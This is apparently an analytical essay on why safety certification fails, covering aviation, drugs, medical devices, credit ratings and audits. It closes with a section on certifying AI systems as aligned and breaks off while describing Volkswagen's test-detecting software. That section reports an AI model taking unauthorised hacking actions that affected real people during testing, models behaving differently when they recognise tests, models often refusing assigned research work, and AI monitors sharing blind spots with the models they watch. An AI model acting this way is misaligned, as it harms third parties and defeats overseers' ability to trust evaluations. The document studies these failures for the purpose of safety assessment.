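The tests were uninformative for reasons that varied from case to case. Nobody at Grünenthal asked whether thalidomide harmed embryos, and AECL never asked whether software errors could cause an overdose, but the crew at Macondo did test for the right hazard. Analysts wrongly assumed that reactor safeguards would fail independently and underestimated how often mortgages would fail together, but this kind of error played no part in the thalidomide case. Other tests did not match conditions in service, since De Havilland's test cabin lasted longer than the ones passengers flew in, and Boeing's simulator test left out the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Merck did not have this problem with Vioxx, because it had tested the actual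 drug on thousands of patients.

Other causes affected how people responded to a result. Merck, NASA, AECL and the staff at Macondo found reassuring explanations for bad news. De Havilland's fatigue test went well, so the company had nothing to explain away. Boeing, TEPCO and Merck held evidence that could cost them a lot of money, whereas the reviewers who complained about small leaks before the Three Mile Island accident had published their report.

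Time pressure favoured approval in some cases. Under American law, new drugs were approved automatically unless the FDA objected in time, and BP was trying to finish with an expensive rig. TEPCO had too little time pressure, because its regulator did not expect the tsunami recheck until 2016 and the company could put it off.

All these causes can make an unsafe product more likely to pass, but they need different remedies. An independent inspector might have reported Boeing's simulator result, but would probably not have questioned the Comet's original strength test, because the regulator shared de Havilland's mistaken belief about fatigue.

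### An experiment on who pays the auditor

Studying disasters alone cannot show that these causes lead to false assurance, because safe products also have deadlines and makers who pay for the tests. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on one of these causes, the checker's dependence on the company it checks.

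The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors were probably inventing some of their measurements.

The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the measurements without notice. In the second year, auditors whose figures came closer to these re-checks earned more.

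Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulate air pollution, but re-checks showed that only 41% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and the new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%.

These figures show that a clean report was weak evidence of compliance under the old rules. About 56% of all readings were truly within the limit. If auditors never wrongly reported a reading as over the limit, a clean report raised the chance that a reading was within it only to about 66%. Under the new rules, the same assumption gives a chance of about 92% after a clean report.

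Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Under the new rules, they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain, because capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimate by nearly half.

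The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. But reported pollution jumped when they began paying for accuracy, which suggests that the payments mattered. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in 2015.

Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence about credit ratings. One study compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by companies and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

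The Gujarat results apply best to cases like the mortgage ratings, where the checker could have given a more accurate answer but had a reason not to. They apply less to cases where nobody knew which question to ask.

### A safety case for an aircraft assumed safe

An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), found that the defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had missed this danger in a safety case they finished about 18 months before the fire, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

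The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from Haddon-Cave's review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The ministry then accepted BAE's work with little challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

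Thirty years of flying was weak evidence against this kind of fire. By the rule of three, even thirty years without one would rule out only a rate above about one every ten years. The air-to-air refuelling equipment, which contributed to the danger, was added later, so earlier flights were no evidence that it was safe. According to Parallel Project Training's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the review concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss.

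The Nimrod safety case is a clear example of what Rae and Alexander call probative blindness. If its writers would have called the aircraft safe whatever its condition, their conclusion was not evidence of whether it was safe. The document could still do harm by making readers who did not know this more confident in the aircraft's safety.

A team can check for probative blindness before starting work by asking which findings would make it change the product or stop using it. If nobody can name one, the work cannot change anyone's mind. The Vioxx trial, by contrast, produced evidence that could have changed minds. Agreeing in advance which findings would require action might have helped in that case, but it would not have helped the Nimrod team unless someone had also looked for fire risks.

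Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, a credible objection to safety cases. They also point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities work, because this is very hard to measure. The Nimrod case shows that a safety case can be worthless, but not how often this happens.

### Misconduct

Some false assurance comes from lying. Gujarat's auditors made up readings, and Chubu Electric's staff chose earthquake simulations to get the result they wanted. The remedy might seem to be finding and punishing the culprits.

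The Gujarat experiment suggests that the threat of punishment is not enough. The regulator could already strike off auditors who filed false reports, yet false reports were common. The same firms reported much more honestly when their pay no longer depended on pleasing the factory. Misconduct is also a poor explanation for Macondo, where the people who misread the test were risking their own lives.

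### Perrow's normal accidents

*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some technologies are structured in a way that will produce accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads too quickly for anyone to step in. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a crisis in one department rarely stops the others.

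In such a system, several trivial faults can combine into a disaster. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts, each out of order a thousandth of the time, independently of the others. Any particular three are all out of order at once only a billionth of the time. But there are about 166 million sets of three, so at least three parts are out of order about 8% of the time. Most combinations are harmless, but engineers cannot examine them all.

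Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island. Moisture tripped the valves that controlled the cooling water, the backup valves were closed, and a tag hid the light that would have shown they were closed. Nobody could have predicted that exact sequence, but regulators did not need to, because they already had the Reactor Safety Study's findings on small leaks.

Perrow did not claim that most accidents come from small faults combining, and he did not count Challenger as one that did. His theory does not fit thalidomide or Vioxx either, since each drug caused harm without a chain of small faults. The theory is most useful as a warning about adding safeguards, because each new part also creates new ways for faults to combine.

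### Downer's epistemic accidents

Downer argues that some accidents are unavoidable for a different reason: engineers can have good grounds for a belief that turns out to be false. He calls these "epistemic accidents". In April 1988 an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels edged with straps meant to stop cracks from spreading. The design could tolerate a 40-inch crack, and engineers expected inspectors to find any crack long before it grew that large. Instead, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one.

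Laboratory experiments and decades of experience with aluminium aircraft had supported the engineers' belief. Downer concludes that more diligence could not have guaranteed that they would find the error. But the case is not entirely clear, because investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance, and engineers already knew that some early 737s had flaws that made their skin crack.

The accidents Perrow describes come from freak combinations of small faults, which are unlikely to happen twice and from which engineers learn little about the parts involved. In Downer's theory, the cause is a false belief that affects every product built on it, so the same accident can happen again until engineers correct the belief. Downer expects more of these epistemic accidents in highly innovative designs. The Comet fits this well, since it was the first jet airliner and two Comets broke up within three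 months of each other.

Downer's *Rational Accidents* argues that even the most rigorous assessment can contain errors that nobody can detect. If so, the safety of airliners is puzzling. Downer attributes it to ways of managing reliability that are specific to aviation, so aviation's good record is weak evidence that certification will work as well elsewhere.

Limits of knowledge do not excuse every failure. A door panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024, and Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* called the cause simple and preventable.

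Downer's theory best explains the Comet's original certificate and the failure to foresee the magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima. In most of the other cases, someone already had evidence of the danger. The sociologist Barry Turner called such disasters "failures of foresight" and asked why organisations ignore the warnings. Explanations include the normalization of deviance at NASA and regulatory capture in Japan, neither of which requires anyone to lie. This organisational explanation fits more of the cases than Perrow's theory or misconduct, but it depends on how clear the warnings really were.

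### Hindsight and "they should have known"

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. This hindsight bias makes old warnings look clearer than they were.

Suppose 1% of products have a fatal flaw, 90% of those give a warning before the disaster, and 30% of sound products give similar warnings. Someone who studies only disasters will find a warning in 90% of cases, even though only about 3% of all products that give warnings have a fatal flaw.

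A 3% chance of disaster easily justifies a cheap test, even if it may not justify abandoning a product. It is therefore often fairer to fault people for not checking whether a product was safe than for not knowing that it was dangerous.

A fair judgement uses only the information that people had or could reasonably have obtained at the time. It also considers the warnings that came to nothing and the burden of responding in the same way to every similar warning. After the first Comet accident, for example, investigators had sensible reasons to suspect fire or engine failure, but neither was the cause. *Blind spots in the science of safety* (Bosk and Pedersen, 2019) discusses a similar problem in health care, where staff may not have been able to prevent harm that looks preventable afterwards.

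Near misses are especially easy to misread. *Warning, or False Alarm* (Sandman, 2015) suggests that people see a near miss as a warning if they know that the behaviour behind it often causes accidents. If they do not know how dangerous the behaviour is, they may take the lack of harm as evidence that the risk is low. NASA's managers made this mistake when Shuttles with damaged O-rings returned safely.

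Questions and concerns raised before the outcome are good evidence of what was foreseeable. Kelsey asked about thalidomide in pregnancy months before the news from Germany. Canadian officials asked for an independent interlock on the Therac-25's turntable 14 months before the last overdose. A Boeing employee asked about MCAS's reliance on one sensor almost three years before the first crash. These people lacked hindsight, but choosing them because they were right reintroduces some hindsight bias. One would also need to know how many equally reasonable doubts proved unfounded.

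By this standard, the criticism is strongest for Macondo, where the pressure rose three times and repeating the test properly would have taken only hours. TEPCO had a better excuse because experts disagreed about the earthquake, though it could still have taken cheap precautions. De Havilland had the best excuse for putting the Comet into service, but a weaker one for relying on its 1953 fatigue test.

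## How often safety certification fails

The Comet, thalidomide and the 737 MAX are famous because they failed, so they do not show how often certification fails. Regulators also approve thousands of products that never make the news. To estimate the failure rate, researchers have to count every product approved in some period and find out how many proved unsafe.

### Medical devices and the missing denominator

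Counting only failures can lead to the opposite of the correct conclusion. Several studies of recalled medical devices in the United States found that most had reached the market as equivalents of earlier devices, without a full review, and concluded that this route was more dangerous than full review.

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, also counted the devices that makers had not recalled. They took every device that entered the market by either route from 2008 to 2017 and followed it to the end of 2019.

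| Route | Devices | Recalled for any reason | Recalled in the most serious class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 28,246 | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Full review | 310 | 27.1% | 5.2% |

Devices cleared as equivalent to existing ones made up 97% of recalled devices but 99% of all devices. In one analysis that allowed for time on the market, fully reviewed devices had about seven times the risk of a recall of the most serious kind. The FDA reserves full review for products such as pacemakers, and often requires further studies of them after approval, which makes faults easier to find. The higher risk of recall therefore does not mean that full review makes devices dangerous.

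Estimates of recall risk also depend on what counts as a device. Makers often modify a fully reviewed device, and the FDA treats the changes as supplements to the original approval. An earlier study of nearly 6,000 fully reviewed devices put the risk of the most serious type of recall at 0.45%. Dubin and colleagues estimated it at about 6% over nine years, and think the earlier study probably counted supplements as separate devices.

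A newer study, *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026), found that makers had recalled 6.2% of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared as equivalent to existing ones, and 0.3% in the most serious recall class. These recall rates don't measure how often certification was wrong, because a factory can introduce a fault into a sound design.

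### New drugs

*Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a study of all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the drugs for a median of 11.7 years. About 32% had at least one new safety problem serious enough for official action. The FDA issued 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, and 59 safety announcements. Only three drugs, or 1.4%, were withdrawn for safety reasons.

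The failure rate is therefore either about one in three or about one in 70, depending on how failure is defined. The one-in-70 figure is closer to the rate of false certificates, because a drug can have a newly discovered risk and still do more good than harm. The one-in-three figure better measures how much regulators did not know when they approved the drugs.

Other counts of withdrawals are somewhat higher. Rodriguez-Monguio, Seoane-Vazquez and Powers (2023), in *A Comparative Assessment of Approvals and Discontinuations of Systemic Antibiotics*, found that 38 of the 1,310 drugs approved in the United States from 1980 to 2021, or 2.9%, had left the market for safety reasons. They warn that this count may be too low, since companies need not explain why they stop selling a drug. In Canada, the count was 19 of 528 drugs approved from 1990 to 2009, or 3.6%, according to *How safe are new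 drugs?*. For Europe, *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* reports that five of 185 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 had left the market in at least one of four countries by April 2013.

Drugs for severe or rare diseases have more warnings but not many more withdrawals. Of 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early on preliminary evidence, 69% later had a safety action and two left the market for safety reasons, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* also gives 69% for rare-disease drugs, with no permanent withdrawals for safety reasons. Both studies counted milder label changes than Downing's did, which explains part of the difference. Patients with few other treatments may also reasonably accept more risk.

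Drug trials are too small and short to reveal many safety problems. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, even a trial in which none of 1,000 patients has a particular injury rules out only rates above about 1 in 330. Downing told Pharmacy Times, in *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, that new risks emerged four years after approval on average, so any count that stops sooner will miss many of them. An older study cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years.

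Downing and colleagues also found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline. This may be because time pressure makes approval more likely, or because difficult applications take longer and carry more risk.

### Airliners

Airlines had eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

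Few of these accidents come from faulty equipment. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers larger Western-built jets, which had 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025. It attributes five to the failure of an engine or another system, a category that also includes poor maintenance. The categories are only a rough guide to design flaws. MCAS played the same part in the Ethiopian and Lion Air 737 MAX crashes, but only the Ethiopian crash is among the five. The Lion Air crash must be in another category, because none of the five involved an airline from Asia or the Pacific. The summary leaves out the June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because its cause was still undetermined.

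Those two crashes bring the total to seven accidents. Jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. Even if they averaged only half that per year over the decade, seven accidents would be one per 56 million hours. The British regulators behind aviation's safety target allowed one per ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems combined, so airliners have stayed well within that limit.

Regulators, however, certify types of aircraft, not individual flights. Accident statistics do not record how many types had a fatal design flaw that certification missed, but Boeing's list allows a rough count. Of the 11 groups of airliners on it that entered service from 1999 onwards, five have had a crash that destroyed the aircraft and killed someone. Four of these had one such crash each. Three were collisions, with a helicopter, another aeroplane and a fire engine, and in the other the aircraft landed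 short of a runway in fog. The fifth group, the 737 MAX, had two such crashes.

Certification is therefore known to have missed a fatal design flaw in one of the 11 groups. If investigators trace the Air India crash to the 787's design, the count will rise to two. With so few groups, the true share with a missed flaw could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 40%. There is much stronger evidence that the average flight is safe than that the next certificate will be reliable.

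### Top credit ratings

Credit ratings are opinions rather than safety certificates, but decades of records show how often the best-rated debts default. S&P Global reports that 0.34% of companies it rated AAA defaulted within five years. The figure for structured finance, which includes securities built from mortgages and other debts, was 3.49%, about ten times as high.

The figure for AAA structured finance is also worse than the record of much lower-rated companies. Even at BBB-, the lowest investment grade, only 2.31% of companies defaulted within five years, according to S&P's 2025 study, as cited in Sheridan (2026). The structured finance figure covers more than the mortgage products at the centre of the 2008 crisis, and it counts only one AAA security from each deal. It is still strong evidence that an AAA grade meant something different for this new kind of product than it did for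 companies.

Credit ratings of ordinary companies have continued to work well. No company defaulted in 2025 while rated investment grade, though one that defaulted had held such a rating the year before. Of the 130 companies that had a rating at the start of 2024 and defaulted that year, 97 were already in the lowest category, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025).

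### Why the rates differ

One reason is that some technologies have far more operating experience than others. Jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, equal to about 8,900 years of continuous flight. At that rate, they gain as much operating experience in 20 months as the world's commercial reactors had by 2014. A new drug may have been tested for only a few hundred patient-years when it goes on sale.

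Experience is most useful when the new product resembles the old ones. An airliner's maker can learn from earlier airliners, and a rating agency can learn from decades of rating corporate bonds. But a new molecule can behave differently from its chemical relatives, and mortgage CDOs did not behave like corporate bonds.

Feedback also differs in speed and clarity. When an airliner crashes, the public usually knows within hours, and investigators can usually establish why. When a patient on a new drug has a heart attack, the doctor cannot tell whether the drug caused it. A mortgage security can pay investors on time for years and then default when house prices fall, by which time banks may have sold thousands more.

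These explanations come from comparing fields that differ in many other ways, including what counts as a failure. They are plausible, but nobody has tested them the way the Gujarat researchers tested payments to auditors.

### Downer's argument about airliners

Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that regulators predict the safety of new airliners well because they really base their predictions on how earlier airliners have performed, rather than on tests. Once satisfied that the changes will do no harm, they expect the new aircraft to be about as reliable.

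This works because airliners change slowly. Makers expected electronic flight controls and composite materials to save weight and fuel, but waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades. Investigators also study crashes in great detail, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years, and makers use the findings to correct later designs. Most of these lessons are specific to one kind of aircraft, so many of them don't apply to a radically new design.

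Downer's main example is Concorde, which had an unusual wing, new alloys and twice the speed of other airliners. Its record looked perfect until a Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, but the fleet made only about 50,000 flights in 27 years. By the rule of three, even 50,000 flights without a crash could exclude only crash rates above 60 per million flights. With one crash, Concorde's rate was 20 per million, many times that of ordinary jets.

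| Generation of jet | First in service | Fatal accidents per million flights, latest ten-year average |
|---|---|---|
| Early jets | 1952 | 2.45 |
| Better autopilots | 1964 | 1.11 |
| Electronic displays | 1980 | 0.14 |
| Electronic flight controls | 1988 | 0.04 |

The table's figures come from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026). The figures for the first generation end around 1981 and those for the second around 2008, when few of these aircraft were still flying. Airbus places Concorde in the second generation. If Concorde had been as safe as that generation's average, it would have had about a 5% chance of at least one fatal crash in 50,000 flights. So Downer is probably right that Concorde was less safe, although a single crash is not enough to prove it.

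The newest generation of aircraft has the best safety record, even though its electronic flight controls were a major innovation, which might seem to count against Downer. Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison, because its aircraft made 79% of that generation's flights in 2025. But the difference from the previous generation is large, and both figures cover the same decade. Downer can reply that electronic flight controls already had a long record of military use.

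The weak point in Downer's argument is what counts as a small change. Downer acknowledges a study in which many engineers called the move to composites radical. If one describes every successful innovation as gradual, no evidence could count against the theory. A fair test would have experts rate how novel each design is before it enters service.

A regulator who copied aviation's certification paperwork for a new kind of machine would not have the 70 years of flights and crashes that aviation has used to correct its methods.

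### Failures that nobody notices

Some harm never comes to light, so counts of known failures can make certification look better than it is, even if famous cases make it look worse.

Suppose two drugs are each taken by a million people a year. The first causes a rare deformity, raising the number of cases from 10 to 110. The second raises the number of heart attacks from 10,000 to 11,000, so it harms ten times as many people. But a doctor with 100 patients on each drug would be astonished to see even one case of the deformity, and would expect about one heart attack a year whether or not the second drug caused any.

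A trial would also struggle to detect the second drug's effect, because researchers would need about 160,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of finding a rise from 1% to 1.1%. Thalidomide resembled the first drug, and doctors still took years to identify the harm it caused. Vioxx was between the two, since it raised the risk of a common disease, but by enough for a trial to detect.

The number of people who use a product also affects whether its harms are discovered. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, reviewed 166 drugs that had left the American market since 1955. They caution that the widely used drugs on the list were not necessarily more toxic, because harm is easier to notice when more people take a drug. Similarly, drugs for rare diseases may have had no permanent safety withdrawals partly because so few people take them.

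A field may have more recorded failures because its regulators look harder for them, so it would be a mistake to rank regulators by how rarely they admit a problem. Downing saw the frequent new warnings as a sign that the FDA takes its duty to monitor drugs seriously.

### Wrongful rejections

A fair count of certification failures has to include the safe products that a regulator rejects, because it could avoid approving any unsafe product by approving nothing. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 proposed drugs are safe, and that the regulator wrongly rejects 5% of these and wrongly approves 20% of the unsafe ones. It will approve 855 safe drugs and 20 unsafe ones, so only 2.3% of approved drugs will be unsafe, which is close to real withdrawal rates. But it will also have rejected 45 safe drugs, more than twice the number of unsafe drugs it approved.

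The 20 unsafe drugs may eventually show up in withdrawal statistics, but the 45 safe ones will not, because nobody can observe how patients would have done on a drug they never received. Estimates of the harm caused by delay, such as Wardell's for practolol, have to rely on evidence from other countries or similar drugs.

Products that return to the market provide a few examples of this kind of error. Bindel and Seifert's list includes doxylamine, an ingredient in a popular remedy for nausea in pregnancy. The remedy's maker, the successor to the company that had tried to sell thalidomide in the United States, withdrew it in 1983 after lawsuits over suspected birth defects. Later research did not support the suspicion, and in 2013 the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again. American women had gone 30 years without an approved drug for the condition. Because lawsuits rather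 than the FDA forced the withdrawal, it is an example of excessive caution in general more than of a regulator's mistake.

The leukaemia drug ponatinib returned to the market much faster. Sales stopped in 2013 because of dangerous blood clots and resumed two months later for a narrower group of patients. The quick return was not clearly a mistake, since the pause gave officials time to decide who should still receive the drug.

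A low failure rate does not show how much the checking contributes. If only 20 of 1,000 proposed drugs were unsafe, a regulator that approved all 1,000 without reviewing them would have a failure rate of 2%. Judging the regulator requires knowing how many unsafe drugs it rejected.

### Mature products and the first of a kind

The evidence supports a good deal of trust in new versions of mature products. Serious failures are uncommon among airliners, top-rated corporate bonds, and devices that resemble earlier ones. But that trust should not automatically extend to a product's new features. The 737 MAX was built on 50 years of experience with 737s, but none of it involved MCAS. Anyone judging such a product should treat the parts without a track record as a new product.

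These base rates are a poor guide to a product that is the first of its kind, because nearly all of them describe products with close predecessors. With no past projects, the formula given earlier for a development method's next success, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives a chance of one in two. That figure reflects the lack of any record and is not evidence that half of new technologies are dangerous.

In the available examples, newer kinds of product failed more often than established ones, which is a reason for caution, although none of the comparisons isolates the effect of novelty. Early jets had a fatal accident about every 400,000 flights, about 60 times the latest rate for jets with electronic flight controls. AAA structured products defaulted ten times as often as AAA companies. Fully reviewed medical devices, which are often novel, had more serious recalls than devices cleared as equivalent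 to existing ones, though they also do more dangerous jobs.

One response is to let a new product build up a record before many people depend on it. If surgeons had first given the ASR hip to 300 patients and followed them for five years, about 39 would probably have needed a second operation, at the 13% rate later seen in Britain. With an ordinary hip that fails in, say, 4% of patients, the number would have been about 12. That difference would have been hard to miss, but everyone else would have had to wait five years for the hip. The approach works only if harm appears reasonably soon and the first failure is tolerable, so it would have helped little with leaded petrol and is risky for reactors.

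## What carries over to certifying an AI system as aligned

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when unobserved. No regulator certifies AI systems as aligned, so nobody can count how often such certificates are false. Many of the causes of false assurance in the historical cases also apply to AI. Unlike the Comet and the 737 MAX, however, AI systems can sometimes detect when they are being tested.

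### What the certificate would claim

The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software on its own, because the danger from software depends on what it controls. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that the makers of general-purpose AI models do not know where people will use them. A useful certificate would therefore have to specify a use, a set of safeguards and a failure rate. It might state, for example, that a coding assistant with access to a company's servers takes a seriously harmful, unauthorised action in fewer than one in ten million tasks.

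Nobody has agreed on what rate would be acceptable. Risk assessors usually combine a harm's probability with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that this method breaks down if the harm could be catastrophic for all of humanity, because even a negligible probability then looks intolerable. The paper points to the British rule of reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Applying that rule still requires some estimate of the risk.

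The words "including when unobserved" are the hardest part of the claim to check, because testing a system means observing it. Testers have to hide the observation from the system, or infer from other evidence how it would behave unobserved.

### The evidence available now

In a behavioural test, researchers give a model a task that offers a chance to misbehave and record what it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether four models would sabotage research. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to do the work. The result is evidence against frequent sabotage in situations like those tested, but it cannot rule out rare sabotage.

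Researchers can also inspect a model's internals. They can record every calculation it makes with its billions of numbers, but they understand only a small part of what these calculations mean.

Monitoring covers what the model does and, often, the reasoning it writes out before acting. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading AI companies and other organisations, called this written reasoning a promising way to catch an intent to misbehave. It also warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and might stop working as models change.

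The last kind of evidence is the record of real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mixture of all these kinds of evidence, drawn from fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers search for failures.

### Safety cases for AI

A developer can combine the evidence in a safety case. The developer starts with a claim, such as that a model will not cause a catastrophe in a stated use, then lists the events that could make the claim false, argues that the risk of each is acceptably low, and attaches the evidence. Published outlines include one for arguing that a model is not capable of a serious cyberattack and another for arguing that safeguards would stop a model even if it tried to cause harm. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

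Some safety engineers think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following the method behind it. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds nothing unacceptable, and argues that it is safe to release. In aviation, engineers build the case throughout development, so it can change the design. A jet engine is safe mainly because of how engineers designed it, and the final tests are only part of the argument.

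Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern airliner has crashed because its makers failed to build something to specification. They trace the failures to the safety requirements, as with MCAS, whose designers did not account for the danger of one faulty sensor. Deciding what could go wrong is therefore the most important step, and they found that discussions of AI safety neglected it. They also argue that when nobody understands how a system works, testing it from outside gives "very low confidence". They recommend a simpler guard that checks the AI's actions, which is useful when an answer is easier to check than to produce.

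A review of company and government policies found no mention of layered defences. That criticism is now partly out of date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes isolated test environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring as successive layers of defence.

Other critics think safety cases could make false assurance worse. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing them is bad for people's thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could stop testing once it had one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that these are faults of "paper safety", which means writing safety cases to approve a decision already made. They say a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk for as long as the product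 is in use.

This reply is right about the intended method, but the Nimrod aircraft's safety case was worthless even though experienced contractors wrote it in an industry that had used the method for years. As a partial remedy, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing down every serious doubt and either refuting it or openly accepting it as a remaining risk. This will work much better if some of the doubts come from people who do not need the model to pass.

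### Which of the old causes apply

| Cause of false assurance | Earlier example | How far it applies to AI |
|---|---|---|
| The tested specimen differed from the product | Comet | Hardly at all |
| Nobody looked for the failure mode | Thalidomide | Partly |
| The test did not resemble real use | 737 MAX | Strongly |
| One cause could defeat several safeguards | Reactors | Strongly |
| People relied on an earlier version's record | Therac-25 | Strongly |
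| People explained away bad results | Macondo | Strongly, though some developers have resisted it |
| Time pressure | Macondo | Strongly |
| The maker chose or paid the checker | Credit ratings | Strongly |
| The regulator served the industry | Fukushima | Weakly so far |
| Staff falsified evidence | Hamaoka | Weakly, on present evidence |

Every copy of a released model contains the same numbers, so testers can examine the exact product, whereas De Havilland's test cabin was stronger than the ones in service. But every copy also has the same flaws.

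Misalignment is a known danger, and researchers have been looking for deceptive AI for years, but harm can still appear where nobody is looking. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could hack a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

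Behaviour in tests can be better or worse than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. This error is less dangerous than the one in Boeing's simulator, which made pilots look better, but the score is still a poor measure of behaviour in service.

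Shared causes of failure are a serious problem because developers now often use one language model to monitor another. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks and its monitor misses one case in 100. If the two fail independently, misbehaviour gets through once in a million tasks. But if a tenth of the misbehaviour takes a form that the monitor never detects, misbehaviour gets through about 11 times as often. Two models with similar training may well share such a blind spot.

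In the Mythos 5 incident, the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, which makes it tempting to excuse its behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that its reasons for thinking so were invalid. In reruns, it often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model believed it was in a simulation. The staff at Macondo instead explained away a warning sign by accepting the "bladder effect".

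Time pressure is already a problem in AI testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid AI development and rising computing costs are straining the researchers who test new models.

There is little evidence so far of regulatory capture, partly because there is no certifying regulator to capture. AISI does depend on developers' cooperation, and says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on them. Its dependence gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, although it has published unflattering results. Outright fraud may also be less of a problem than it was at Hamaoka. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed further cases of worrying behaviour by its own models, including fabricating information (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors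 during testing*).

### Volkswagen's cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software switched on the full emissions controls when it detected an emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had run. In a laboratory test the car runs on rollers, so its wheels turn but nobody steers. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

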